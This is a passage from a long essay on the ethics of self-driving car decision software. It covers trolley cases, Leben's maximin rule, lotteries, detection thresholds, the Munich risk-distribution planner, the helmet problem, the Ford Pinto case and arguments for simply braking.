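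Foot's distinction separates the two crashes. Like the tram, the car heading for the five pedestrians will kill somebody whatever it does, so it should swerve. In the other crash, the truck is the danger to the passengers, and the car would have to kill the pedestrian to rescue them, so it should stay on the road. Software could detect the relevant facts, such as which vehicle crossed the line, but a designer has no reason to make the planner respond to them this way unless she accepts something like Foot's distinction.

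That distinction doesn't explain why Thomson's passer-by may turn the trolley. In 1985, Thomson suggested that this is permissible because the passer-by makes an existing threat fall on fewer people, using means that don't in themselves violate anyone's rights. Moving a switch violates nobody's rights, whereas pushing a man off a footbridge or cutting up a patient does. This reasoning probably doesn't permit the car to mount the pavement, because the car would be creating a new threat to the pedestrian rather than diverting the truck towards him.

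Thomson changed her mind about the passer-by in *Turning the Trolley* (2008). She imagined giving the passer-by a third option, turning the trolley onto a track where she is standing. Thomson argued that morality doesn't require the passer-by to die for five strangers, but that if she wouldn't sacrifice herself, she can't decently sacrifice the man on the side track without his consent. Thomson thought the same held without the third option, so the passer-by must let the five die. The driver may still turn the trolley, because otherwise he will kill the five himself. This brought Thomson's view close to Foot's again. She had been writing about the problem for more than thirty years, and no new facts prompted the change.

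### How far trolley cases apply to cars

Nyholm and Smids think it is a mistake to treat programming cars as a real-world trolley problem. In a trolley case, one person decides on the spot and may consider only a few features of the situation. Programming a car means planning ahead, and it should involve many people, including citizens, lawyers, engineers and manufacturers, who can consider anything they think relevant. Trolley cases also leave out moral and legal responsibility, but after a real crash people will want to know who is responsible.

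Trolley cases also stipulate what will happen, but the car in Nyholm and Smids' truck example can't be sure how heavy the truck's load is, how slippery the road is, or whether the pedestrian will step out of the way. The truck driver might brake half a second before impact, making the collision much less severe. Many people would refuse to hit the pedestrian if it were certain to kill him, but Nyholm and Smids think many would accept a 1 per cent chance of killing him to save the five passengers. They also mention that different principles might suit planning and emergencies. Minimising expected deaths may be easier to justify as an advance policy than as a standard for judging what a driver did in a panic.

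These are good reasons not to program people's verdicts about trolleys into a car, but the question that Foot and Thomson disagreed about still arises when the outcomes are uncertain. A designer who knows that swerving would create a 1 per cent risk for a pedestrian still has to decide whether creating that risk is worse than leaving a passenger exposed to an equal one.

According to Nyholm and Smids, Kamm takes the trolley problem to be the question of why some people, using certain methods, may kill a smaller number to save a greater number, while others, using different methods, may not. This version doesn't require trolleys or tracks, and it includes the surgeon's case. If this is the right question, it also applies to cars, and we can't answer it by counting deaths, because the answer depends on who acts and how the harm comes about. Even if the passer-by may do something, it wouldn't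 follow that a car may do it too.

Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, gives trolley cases a similarly limited role. He compares them to laboratory experiments and denies that they are much like models of real situations. Like Lillehammer, he thinks the trolley problem is about pairs of cases. One of his examples is how to justify the claim that automated vehicles shouldn't swerve, even if people should divert the trolley in a similar-looking case. Nyholm and Smids also accept that the cases have theoretical uses, so the disagreement is partly about what "trolley problem" refers to.

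### The worst-off first

Derek Leben, a philosopher at the University of Pittsburgh at Johnstown, proposed a different rule in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017). It draws on the political philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position in it. Rawls thought they would use maximin. Leben applies this to crashes by asking what self-interested people would choose if they knew everyone's chance of survival on each path but not which person they would be.

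Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) works through an example with one passenger and four pedestrians. The last column gives the expected deaths, calculated from the chances of survival, but Leben's program doesn't use that column.

| Path | Passenger's chance of survival | Each pedestrian's chance of survival | Lowest chance | Expected deaths |
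|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3.81 |
| Swerve into a wall | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.03 |

The program has four steps:

1. Estimate each person's chance of survival on each path.
2. Find the lowest chance on each path, here 0.05 and 0.01.
3. Choose the path on which that lowest chance is highest, here braking.
4. If paths tie, set the tied figures aside and compare the next lowest. If there is nothing left to compare, choose at random.

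So the car brakes and probably kills four pedestrians, because the passenger would be slightly worse off hitting the wall than any pedestrian would be if hit by the car. If the 0.05 and the 0.01 were swapped, the car would swerve.

The rule seems to reward people for being vulnerable, which might discourage them from protecting themselves, but Leben replies that such crashes are rare and that precautions help in all the others. He grants that the result of the example is counterintuitive, but he thinks any moral rule will have counterintuitive results if a car follows it consistently. He answers the complaint that survival isn't all that matters by saying that the program could also use quality-adjusted life years, a health care measure that combines the length and quality of life. Philosophical Disquisitions adds that cars would then need access to everyone's score, which would have considerable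 social drawbacks.

The philosopher Geoff Keeling argues for rejecting the rule in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017). One difficulty is that a tiny gain for one person can outweigh enormous losses for many others. Suppose, in an extreme case, that on one path a single person has a 0.010 chance of survival and a thousand others are safe. On another path, his chance rises to 0.011, but each of the thousand has only a 0.012 chance. Maximin favours the second path, which raises one person's chance by 0.001 and causes about 988 additional deaths.

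Keeling also questions whether self-interested people would choose maximin. Rawls was concerned with the distribution of "primary goods", things that anyone would want whatever else they wanted. Survival may be one of these, but a chance of survival is only a gamble on it. Keeling appeals to the Archimedean property, a standard assumption about rational gambling. It implies that a rational person will risk any outcome, however bad, for something better if the risk is small enough. A person who follows maximin strictly won't take the risk, however small it is. Leben himself observes that most people accept a very small chance of dying for the benefits of air travel.

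The table above illustrates the same point. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the five people would have a 24 per cent chance of surviving if the car braked and a 79 per cent chance if it swerved. If she cared only about surviving, she would want it to swerve. The economist John Harsanyi used this sort of reasoning to defend maximising the average. Leben rejects Harsanyi's rule because it allows the happiness of many people to outweigh the suffering of one. The two could agree on all the crash statistics and still disagree about this. Leben's 2017 paper simply adopts Rawls's assumption that people would use maximin, and Parfit notes that Rawls wouldn't have applied the principle to individuals.

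Even the tie-breaking rule involves a moral choice. Leben's original program set aside all the tied lowest figures at once. If either five people or one will certainly die, this removes every death from both sides and the program chooses at random. In *Ethics for Robots*, the program sets aside only one tied figure from each side at a time, a rule known as leximin. One death on each side then cancels out, four remain on one side, and the program saves the five. Leben made the change because the original version treated giving three people 1, 2 and 2 units of some good as equal to giving them 1, 1 and 2, although the first distribution is better for one person and worse for nobody. This is a good reason, but the small revision also moved the program from Taurek's answer to Parfit's.

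Under leximin, the number of people matters only when their chances of survival are exactly equal. If each of the five has a 0.0100 chance of surviving a collision and the one person has a 0.0099 chance, the program protects the one. A car's estimates will rarely be exactly equal, so whether it saves one person or five could depend on measurement error. Designers could treat nearly equal chances as ties, but they would have to decide how close the chances must be.

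Leben doesn't claim that his rule is value-free. In his book, the car estimates each person's risk from the impact's speed and angle, how well protected the person is, and perhaps their size and age. He thinks the process up to this point involves no moral assumptions, but that going further requires some major ones. Suppose a path carries a risk of 10 for the car's occupant and 80 for a cyclist. A utilitarian would score the path at 90, Leben at 80, and a designer who cares only about the occupant at 10.

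Leben defends maximin with the theory that morality developed to solve the problem of cooperation among self-interested creatures, and that some solutions are objectively better than others, much as some bridges are. Even if he is right and maximin is the correct value to put into the car, an algorithm that uses it is not value-free. Brändle and Schmidt object that proposals such as his often depend on one comprehensive moral doctrine, and that people who hold a different doctrine may have no reason to accept them.

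### Tossing a coin

If nobody can justify favouring one side, it may seem fairest to leave the choice to chance. A planner could toss a simulated coin between two groups, whatever their size. Or it could hold a weighted lottery, giving each person one ticket, drawing one at random, and saving the winner's whole group. For five people against one, with certain death for whichever group loses, the results are as follows.

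| Rule | Chance of survival for each of the five | Chance of survival for the one | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 |
| Weighted lottery | 5/6 | 1/6 | 1.67 |
| Save the larger group | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The coin toss gives all six people the highest equal chance of being saved. The weighted lottery gives each extra person some influence, which partly answers Kamm and Scanlon. When a second person joins one side of a one-against-one case, that side's chance rises from a half to two-thirds. The person on the other side still has a chance, but would have none if the planner always saved the larger group. With one person against five, however, the weighted lottery carries a one-in-six risk that five people die and one lives.

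Taurek thought the coin best expressed his equal concern and respect for each person, and he never presented it as a way of avoiding a moral judgement. Sanders likewise explains that the coin only represents some procedure which acknowledges that each individual has the same amount to lose. Parfit thinks equal concern means giving equal weight to every life, and someone who agrees with him will want the car to save the larger group. Both views treat people as equals but differ on what that requires.

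Parfit accepts that giving people equal chances has some value. If you can save only one of two strangers, tossing a coin gives both of them a chance, and one is saved either way. If you can save either one stranger's life or another's arm, Parfit thinks the risk to the life outweighs the value of giving both a chance. He thinks the same about saving five people or one. It is bad luck for David, the one person, that he is in the smaller group, but tossing a coin would only transfer the bad luck to others.

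In *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, Lawlor takes a position between Taurek's and Parfit's. He believes that numbers count, but that tossing a coin also has moral value, which can sometimes outweigh the value of saving the greater number. His example is a choice between saving 1,000,000 people and saving 1,000,001. A designer who agreed with him would need to decide how large a difference in numbers should rule out the coin, which would be another value judgement.

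When risks are unequal, an equal chance of selection no longer gives people an equal chance of survival. Suppose one path gives Ann a 0.5 risk of death and the other gives Ben a 0.1 risk. A fair coin leaves Ann with an overall risk of 0.25 and Ben with 0.05. To equalise their risks, the planner would have to choose Ann's path one time in six, leaving each with a risk of about 0.083. Always choosing Ben's path would minimise the total risk, but Ben would bear all of it. A random-number generator can carry out any of these policies, but somebody has to choose the odds first.

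Somebody also has to decide who takes part in the lottery. Frischmann and Selinger's propane example includes two lotteries, one that exempts the passenger and one that gives the passenger a one-in-three chance of bearing the impact.

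## How risk is weighed in the driving software

Ordinary driving involves very small risks to a great many people, whereas rescue cases and lotteries mostly concern people who face a large risk of death. In *Can You Program Ethics Into a Self-Driving Car?* (2016), Goodall puts the typical American driver's crash rate at one every 257,000 kilometres, or about one every 12 years. But a car constantly changes these small risks, for instance by how much room it leaves a cyclist or how early it slows for a junction. Making one person safer this way can put someone else at more risk or make them late. In *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020), Goodall treats decisions about how much risk to accept and how to divide it as ethical ones, even in simple manoeuvres.

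One of Goodall's examples comes from a patent Google obtained in 2014. A self-driving car is in the middle lane of three, between a small car on one side and a large truck on the other. It protects itself by moving slightly away from the truck and towards the small car, as many human drivers do without thinking. Goodall accepts that this lowers the overall risk, but he questions whether the people in the small car should bear more of it just because their car is small. The rule could have substantial effects if every self-driving car followed it, unlike the habit of a single driver.

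### Braking for something that may not be a person

Before a planner can distribute risk among people, the perception software has to find them, and it's often unsure. Suppose it gives a probability *p* that a shape ahead is a pedestrian. If the car brakes and nobody is there, it has made a needless stop, which delays people and might cause a rear-end collision. If it doesn't brake and somebody is there, it hits them. Let C_false be the cost of the needless stop and C_miss the cost of the missed person. On the simplifying assumption that braking would prevent the collision and that a correct decision costs nothing, braking has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_false and driving on has an expected cost of *p* × C_miss. The car should therefore brake when

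$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If a needless stop carries a penalty of 1 and a missed person a penalty of 999, the threshold is 0.001, so the car brakes for anything with more than a one in a thousand chance of being a person. Another designer, who worries more about rear-end collisions, might set the penalty for a needless stop at 10, which would raise the threshold to about 0.01. If both cars gave the same shape a 0.005 probability of being a person, only the first would brake.

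Crash records show how often hard braking injures people in the car behind, but not how many delays or neck injuries are as bad as a pedestrian's death. An engineer may never write down such a ratio. But if she sets the car to brake when the probability of a pedestrian ahead reaches 0.02, because that gives a comfortable ride, the car behaves as if she had decided that failing to brake for a pedestrian is 49 times as bad as braking unnecessarily.

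Uber faced the same trade-off with the car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Uber had programmed the car to hold back hard braking for one second after detecting an emergency, because the company was concerned about false alarms. Similar thresholds apply to other manoeuvres. Goodall points out that it will rarely be certain that a car can safely cross a double yellow line. Engineers have to decide in advance whether to require 98 per cent confidence or 99.99 per cent, and whether the figure should differ when the car is avoiding a fallen pedestrian rather than a plastic bag.

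One way to set these ratios is to convert everything into money. When Goodall was writing, the US Department of Transportation recommended spending $9.1 million to prevent one death and valued an hour of personal travel at $26.44. A planner that used both figures would price a ten-second delay for one person at about 7 cents, and would accept the delay only if it lowered the chance of a death by at least 1 in 124 million. The department inferred the value of preventing a death from market data, including the extra pay people demand for dangerous jobs and the prices they pay for smoke alarms. These data measure what people will pay to reduce risks to themselves, but they don't establish how much risk a passenger in a hurry may impose on a pedestrian.

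Even if every pedestrian has the same C_miss, the car may not protect them equally. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Xinyue Li and colleagues, 2024) tested eight pedestrian detectors and found that the proportion of children they missed was about 20 per cent higher than the proportion of adults. At night, detection also differed significantly between men and women. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Benjamin Wilson and colleagues, 2019) found that standard detectors were less accurate for pedestrians with darker skin. Both studies tested camera-based detectors rather than complete cars, which may also have radar and laser range-finders, so the differences on the road could be smaller.

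Suppose a detector gives a half-hidden adult a probability of 0.002 and an equally hidden child 0.0008. With a threshold of 0.001, the car brakes for the adult but not for the child, although nobody decided that children matter less. Training the detector on more pictures of children might fix this, and hardly anyone would object. Until then, engineers could lower the threshold for everyone and accept more needless stops, or lower it only for small figures. They also need to decide whether the detector should miss as few people as possible or miss the same proportion of each group, because the best setting for one aim may not be the best for the other.

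### A planner that combines several principles

Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp, of the Technical University of Munich, developed the best-known published design for distributing risk. They describe it in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, which came out in a journal in 2023. Their planner repeats four steps as the car drives:

1. Generate many possible paths, and calculate the risk that each one poses to every road user.
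2. Sort the paths into four levels of validity. A path drops to a lower level if, for example, its risk exceeds a fixed maximum.
3. Score the paths at the highest level available.
4. Follow the path with the lowest score, then start again.

The score in step 3 includes risk, comfort and progress towards the destination if there are valid paths, and only risk if there are none.

The risk to each person is the probability of a collision multiplied by its estimated harm. The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go. The harm is a number between 0 and 1 that depends mainly on how much the collision would change that person's speed. That change depends on both parties' speeds and masses and the angle between them. If a 1,500-kilogram car hits a cyclist and bicycle with a combined weight of 100 kilograms, the cyclist's speed changes 15 times as much as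 the car's. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the harm formula to American crash records, separately for people enclosed in a vehicle and people who are not.

The planner's harm figure is based on the probability of at least a serious injury, a category that includes both death and permanent disabling injury. This deliberately avoids judging which of the two is worse. But it has much the same effect as ranking them equally, because the planner treats two collisions alike if they are equally likely to cause a serious injury, even if one is much more likely to kill. Someone who thinks death is far worse than a broken thigh would want a different formula.

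The planner then combines four principles:

| Principle | What the planner calculates |
|---|---|
| Bayes | The average risk over all road users |
| Equality | The average difference in risk between any two road users |
| Maximin | The greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely it is |
| Responsibility | A deduction from the risk of people who are partly responsible for the danger |

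The risk part of the score is

$$J_{\text{risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - w_B J_R$$

where each *J* is the result for one principle, labelled by its initial, and each *w* is a weight. "Maximin" has an unusual meaning here. Leben's rule compares people's chances of survival, but this one ignores probability and looks only at how bad the worst collision would be.

The principles can conflict, and the weights determine which one prevails. Suppose one path gives the car's occupant and a cyclist a risk of 0.10 each. A second path lowers the cyclist's risk to 0.02 and changes nothing else, so it benefits the cyclist without making anyone worse off.

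| Path | Occupant's risk | Cyclist's risk | Average | Difference | Score, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Second | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.14 |

With equal weights, the planner chooses the first path and exposes the cyclist to five times the risk, because that makes the two people's risks equal. With only two people at risk, it makes this sort of choice whenever the equality weight is more than half the Bayes weight. Such choices are the basis of what philosophers call the levelling-down objection to equality. Designers could avoid them by discarding dominated paths before scoring the rest, or by giving equality a lower weight, though they would then have to decide how low to set it.

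Under the responsibility principle, the planner gives less weight to the safety of people who help create a danger. Geisslinger and colleagues would apply it to people who break traffic rules and to drivers who could have avoided a collision, such as one who runs into the car in front. They would also apply it to a small extent to everyone in a motor vehicle, since heavy vehicles create most of the danger on the road. They hope it will deter pedestrians who might otherwise step in front of self-driving cars, knowing the cars will stop. The planner always gives some weight to the safety of the person responsible, but they leave open how large the reduction should be for each kind of violation. They also admit that the software can't distinguish a careless pedestrian from someone who runs into the road to escape an attacker.

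To test the ethical planner, the researchers ran 2,000 simulated scenarios and compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. They looked at the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. The car's own risk was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, but other people's risk was significantly lower under the ethical one, especially for pedestrians and cyclists. But the total harm to other road users from collisions in the simulations was similar under both planners, which the researchers attribute partly to the small number of accidents. They left out the responsibility principle because the simulated road users couldn't react to the car.

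They gave all the principles equal weights, but only as an example. They don't recommend any weights or a maximum acceptable risk, and propose that road users settle these by social consensus. They add that countries, cultures and individuals may want different values. The university's ethics institute (IEAI), where Poszler worked, announced the planner in *Autonomous driving new algorithm distributes risk fairly*. The simulations support the narrower claim that, with one set of weights, the planner exposed pedestrians and cyclists to less risk than a selfish planner did. Whether the result was fair depends on whether those weights were right.

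A safety statistic can also hide how risk is distributed. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, warns that software which minimises the number of crashes might simply shift risk from people in cars to people outside them. If deaths in cars fell from 100 to 60 while pedestrian deaths rose from 50 to 70, total deaths would fall by 20, but pedestrians could reasonably object.

The Munich planner drew criticism. Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) responded to it in the same journal in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. Tolksdorf and colleagues report the objections that it takes some ethical principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose each other. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, cite a complaint that it is unclear how the designers of such planners chose the principles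 or how the planners resolve conflicts between them. This last complaint seems partly unfair to the Munich team, who published their formulas and code. But readers can't tell from a formula that adds up four principles why a given amount of inequality should outweigh a given amount of harm.

### Whose risk, and whose reasons

Tolksdorf and colleagues also object that the Munich planner estimates risk only from the car's perspective. A self-driving car might overtake a slower car through the other driver's blind spot and then move in front of it. The self-driving car has measured the gap and planned its own path, so it assigns a collision a low probability. The other driver didn't see it coming and may reasonably think a collision quite likely. Both estimates can be reasonable because they are based on different information. A designer who cares only about injuries might use the car's estimate,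 since it is based on better data. Another designer might think that frightening people counts against a manoeuvre, or that a surprised driver might react badly, and want the planner to use both estimates.

With the collective cost function, Tolksdorf and colleagues' planner accounts for how uncertain other people are about what the car will do. Researchers don't yet have good models of this uncertainty, so the team set it by hand at three levels. In one simulated merge with this function, the car accelerated into a narrow gap between the first two vehicles when other drivers could predict it well, but slowed down and took a larger gap behind the second when they couldn't. Across the merging scenarios, the car travelled slightly further on average with the collective function than with the egoistic one, as long as other drivers could predict it well, so considering other people's perspectives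 didn't always slow it down. The altruistic function gave the highest collective risk of the three because it exposed the car to so much danger.

Suryana and colleagues ask how well a path fits the reasons of the people it affects. They base this on "meaningful human control", the idea that an automated system should respond to relevant human reasons and that someone should be responsible for what it does. Their example comes from a real drive in which a Tesla stayed behind a cyclist on a road with double yellow lines until the person in the driver's seat took over and overtook. In their simulation, the cyclist rides at 5 kilometres an hour, the speed limit is 30, and there is no oncoming traffic. The car can overtake with a small, medium or large gap, or it can stay behind. They score each path from three points of view:

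- A policymaker wants the car to keep to its lane.
- The driver wants to save time.
- The cyclist wants plenty of room, and doesn't want a car close behind for long.

Suryana and colleagues found that, with equal weights for all three, overtaking with the smallest gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. The ranking changed considerably when they changed the weights. One reason the method favoured the closest pass, despite being designed to include the cyclist, may be that it averages each person's score over the whole path. If a pass scores 0.2 for two frightening seconds and 1 for the other eighteen, it averages 0.92. The Munich planner instead uses the highest risk at any moment on the path, so a short period of danger counts in full. Both are reasonable ways to summarise a path, but averaging lets a long comfortable period compensate for a short dangerous one.

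Suryana and colleagues also multiply the result by a balance factor, which is highest when everyone has equal weight and zero if anyone has no weight. This discourages designers from ignoring someone completely. But for any set of weights, the factor is the same for every path, so it can't change which path is chosen. It is also based on the assumption that equal weights are ideal, whereas some people would give more weight to the cyclist, who could die, than to a driver who might be late.

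Designers could look for such conflicts before they sell the car. In *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity*, Rakow, Collenette and colleagues (2025) propose starting with rough assumptions about what people value, simulating situations in which those values conflict, showing the simulations to the people affected, and then revising the assumptions. Cyclists who watched a simulated car pass them legally might still find it intimidating, and might mention splashed water or noise that the designers had overlooked. Designers would learn more about what people care about, but not how often one value should give way to another. Rakow and colleagues give the example of a rule that environmental concerns should come before efficiency for more than half the distance travelled, but they accept that how often a car may disregard a value is an open question.

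### Weights or constraints

The Munich planner uses both weights and a constraint. The difference between them is clearest in the earlier example of one crash with three paths, where staying gives the occupant a 0.8 risk of death, going left gives two people a 0.5 risk each, and going right gives one person a 0.6 risk. The table shows what happens when a designer changes only the occupant's weight.

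| Occupant's weight | Score for staying | Score for left | Score for right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Stay |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Stay and right tie |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Right |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Right |

Staying beats swerving right once the occupant's weight falls below 0.75, because 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. Doubling the weight wouldn't change the car's choice. A designer might have a good reason to lower it, since the occupant chose to travel in a heavy machine that endangers other people, while the person on the right may just be walking home. The Munich team holds everyone in a motor vehicle slightly responsible for a similar reason. In a planner that counted only expected deaths, with a deduction for responsibility, any deduction above 25 per cent would make the car stay, but the crash data can't establish whether the right figure is 20 or 30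 per cent.

A constraint instead limits the risk that any one person may face. Suppose the limit is 0.5. Staying and going right both exceed it, so the car goes left, although that path has the most expected deaths. If the limit is 0.65, the car can go left or right, and it goes right because that path has fewer expected deaths. Someone still has to choose the limit. It can't be zero, because entering traffic always creates some risk, so the car could never drive. Geisslinger and colleagues note that governments already accept some risk in exchange for mobility when they set speed limits, usually without stating how much.

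People can understand and check constraints more easily than a sum of weighted terms. Constraints can also protect an individual from a planner that would otherwise sacrifice her for many small benefits to other people. However, a strict constraint can have absurd results. Goodall imagines a car that must avoid pedestrians whatever the consequences. When one appears in a two-lane tunnel and the car can't stop in time, it swerves into the path of a bus full of passengers. The rule has the same effect as giving the pedestrian's safety an infinite weight.

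Chris Gerdes and Sarah Thornton, engineers at Stanford University, reject treating traffic laws as hard constraints. According to Goodall, they argue that drivers seem to treat most laws as costs to weigh against other goals, such as getting somewhere faster. A car that treated a double yellow line as a constraint might follow a cyclist for miles, while a car that treated it as a cost could edge over the line when the road was clear. This is a sensible point about how people drive, but it doesn't establish how they ought to. Many drivers also treat the speed limit as a cost, so a designer who copies them on the double yellow line but not on speeding is judging which of their habits are acceptable.

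### The helmet problem

Better estimates of harm can make the results of a cost function seem less fair. In his 2014 paper, Goodall imagines a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom has a helmet. If it minimises expected harm, it will hit the rider with the helmet, who is more likely to survive. For the same reason, it will hit a car with a high safety rating rather than one with a low rating. If it minimises repair costs, it will hit the cheaper of two cars. Minimising harm therefore makes people targets because they have paid for protection. The same problem arises without a crash. Goodall's later article describes a car that treats every life alike and so gives a rider without a helmet more room than one in full protective gear, which seems to punish the careful rider.

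Suppose the rider with the helmet has a 0.3 chance of dying if the car hits him, and the other rider has a 0.5 chance. Always hitting the rider with the helmet gives 0.3 expected deaths, while picking at random gives 0.4. Picking at random therefore adds 0.1 expected deaths but avoids penalising people for protecting themselves, and designers can disagree about whether to accept that trade-off. Those who want to save lives in the long run might accept it, since riders may stop wearing helmets if they know that cars aim at them. Crash data might eventually show how large this effect is. But some people would object to targeting the careful rider even if nobody changed their behaviour.

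Other personal details raise the same problem. Goodall cites an analysis of American crash records which found that, in similar collisions, a female driver was 28 per cent more likely to die than a male driver of similar age, a 70-year-old three times as likely as a 20-year-old, and a drunk driver twice as likely as a sober one. A car with facial recognition could use these figures to reduce expected deaths, and would then tend to aim at young, sober men. Goodall expects many people to find this disturbing.

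Geisslinger and colleagues exclude age and gender from their harm formula but include mass and whether a person is enclosed in a vehicle. All four help to predict injuries, so accuracy can't be the reason for using only some of them. Their planner takes more care around cyclists than around people in cars because cyclists have less protection. Most people would approve of that, but it seems unfair for the same reasoning to favor a motorcyclist without a helmet over one with a helmet. One explanation for the difference is that wearing a helmet is a precaution we want to encourage, while cycling isn't a failure to take one. This explanation is moral, and it would have to be part of the designer's reasons for choosing the inputs.

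Leaving out sensitive information doesn't always solve the problem, because other data can stand in for it. Goodall describes a car that uses past legal settlements to decide how much room to give pedestrians in each district. If people in poor districts accepted smaller payments because they needed the money, the software would treat injuries there as cheaper and drive closer to pedestrians, even if the programmers meant only to use the best available figures.

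### Value functions and the Ford Pinto

Roff thinks decisions like these deserve much more attention than trolley cases. She expects self-driving cars to use a partially observable Markov decision process. The car's exact situation is never certain, so the software assigns probabilities to the possible situations, acts, observes what happens, updates the probabilities and acts again. It chooses actions to maximise total reward over the whole sequence. Engineers define the reward, and the software uses it to estimate a value function, which gives the reward expected from each state. Roff thinks a single choice between certain outcomes is a poor model of this process. She would rather ask engineers why they chose particular objectives and what happens when two conflict, such as saving energy and keeping passengers comfortable.

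Some important choices look purely technical. These methods usually discount later rewards and costs, and Tolksdorf and colleagues also let the designer choose how quickly their planner discounts future risk. If each step lasts a fifth of a second and counts for 90 per cent of the one before, a collision four seconds ahead counts for only about 12 per cent of an immediate one. An engineer might choose this rate to speed up the calculation or smooth the ride, but it also determines how much present inconvenience the car will accept to prevent a later injury.

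Roff is right that these functions affect far more journeys than any dilemma does. She also considers effects outside the car, such as delivery services that improve life in wealthy areas and neglect poor districts without fresh food. But she goes too far when she calls the trolley problem a red herring. The weight that determines how much room a cyclist gets on an ordinary day can also determine whom the car hits in an emergency, and in both cases we have to ask whether the car may redirect danger onto somebody. Her argument also doesn't support the idea of a value-free planner, because she denies that engineers can "encode" ethics and then take no further responsibility for it.

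If the values are in the software, people may one day read them out in court. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, connects this prospect with the Ford Pinto case in *The Trolley and the Pinto* (2017), an essay on cost-benefit analysis in automated driving. The Pinto was a small car whose fuel tank could rupture in a rear-end collision. In 1978, a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages to Richard Grimshaw, who had been severely burned in a Pinto at the age of 13. The judge reduced the award to $3.5 million.

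The Ford Pinto case became notorious partly because of a calculation Ford made in 1973. Ford estimated that a part costing $11 per vehicle would prevent 180 deaths, 180 serious burns and 2,100 vehicle fires. It valued each death at $200,000, each burn at $67,000 and each vehicle at $700, for a total benefit of about $49.5 million. Fitting the part to 12.5 million vehicles would cost about $137 million, so by this calculation it wasn't worth doing. The legal scholar Gary Schwartz pointed out in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) that Ford had prepared the document for regulators, that it concerned fires after rollovers in vehicles of all makes, and that the $200,000 figure came from the regulators themselves. Much of the public still took that figure as the price Ford had put on a customer's life.

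The result depended on that price. With the same engineering estimates, any value above about $690,000 per death would have favoured fitting the part. A planner's cost function makes the same kind of comparison, but does so many times a second and can leave a record. When Goodall was writing, California already required companies testing self-driving cars to hand over sensor data from the 30 seconds before any collision. He expects investigators to reconstruct which alternatives the software evaluated and why it rejected them, and manufacturers to have to defend the car's actions in ways no human driver must.

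It is unclear why the Pinto calculation offended people so much. Some may object to putting any price on a life, although the Department of Transportation does so openly and causes little outrage. Others may think that $200,000 was too low, or that a company shouldn't save money by leaving its customers at risk. Manufacturers could respond to the first objection by publishing and explaining their weights, but they could also try to avoid writing any down, so that a lawyer couldn't find them. Goodall warns that a company could hide a preference for its own passengers inside a complicated neural network, and that nobody might discover it until years of crash statistics revealed it.

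## The engineers' reply: brake and follow the rules of the road

Many engineers think a self-driving car doesn't need to assign weights to different people's safety. They say it should obey the traffic rules, keep a safe distance from everything around it and, if a collision is still likely, brake hard in its own lane. A car programmed this way never compares one person's life with another's, so it may seem to avoid the value judgements in a cost function.

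### The case for braking

Crashes that force a choice between people seem to be extremely rare. Andrew Chatham, an engineer at Alphabet's X division, said that its cars had driven millions of miles without ever having to pick between "the baby stroller or the grandmother", according to Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem,' They've Already Screwed Up* (2016). The World Economic Forum's *Why we have the ethics of self-driving cars all wrong* (2018) argues that collisions like the trolley problem never appear in the news or in court decisions. It notes that about 40,200 Americans died on the roads in 2016 and argues that policymakers should focus on causes such as alcohol and texting.

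David Twohig, who has worked for the driverless taxi company Waymo, goes further. In August 2026, Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* reported his view that the trolley problem is a myth for self-driving cars, because in theory such a car could never end up unable to prevent an accident. The French car site added "Vraiment ?" ("Really?"), and the doubt is reasonable. In Waymo's simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, but only 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. So even a very good driver can't avoid some collisions, although few of these may involve a choice between people.

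Hölzer makes a more careful case for braking in a review of a book on how to regulate these dilemmas. He wrote it as a doctoral candidate at Hamburg University of Technology, but he also works for Mercedes-Benz on the ethics of automated driving. He states that the views are his own. His employer would benefit from a simple rule that it could follow and defend in court, which is a reason to examine the argument closely but not to dismiss it.

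Hölzer argues that current cars don't have the information the philosophers' rules require. They can't reliably recognise someone's age, gender or social status, and they can't always tell how many people are in front of them. A rule that depends on these details would often make the car act on a wrong guess. Swerving also puts people at risk who weren't involved before. The car may not have detected some of them, and any of them may react unpredictably. If the car leaves the road, it may lose grip on a different surface, roll over or hit an obstacle. It would have to estimate all these risks within a fraction of a second. Until cars can do this well enough, Hölzer thinks they should brake.

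Physics supports him. A car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour) that brakes at 8 m/s² slows to 12 metres per second in one second, losing 64 per cent of its kinetic energy. This makes the collision less severe for almost everyone in it, whoever they are. Tyres also have limited grip, so a car can't brake as hard while steering sharply.

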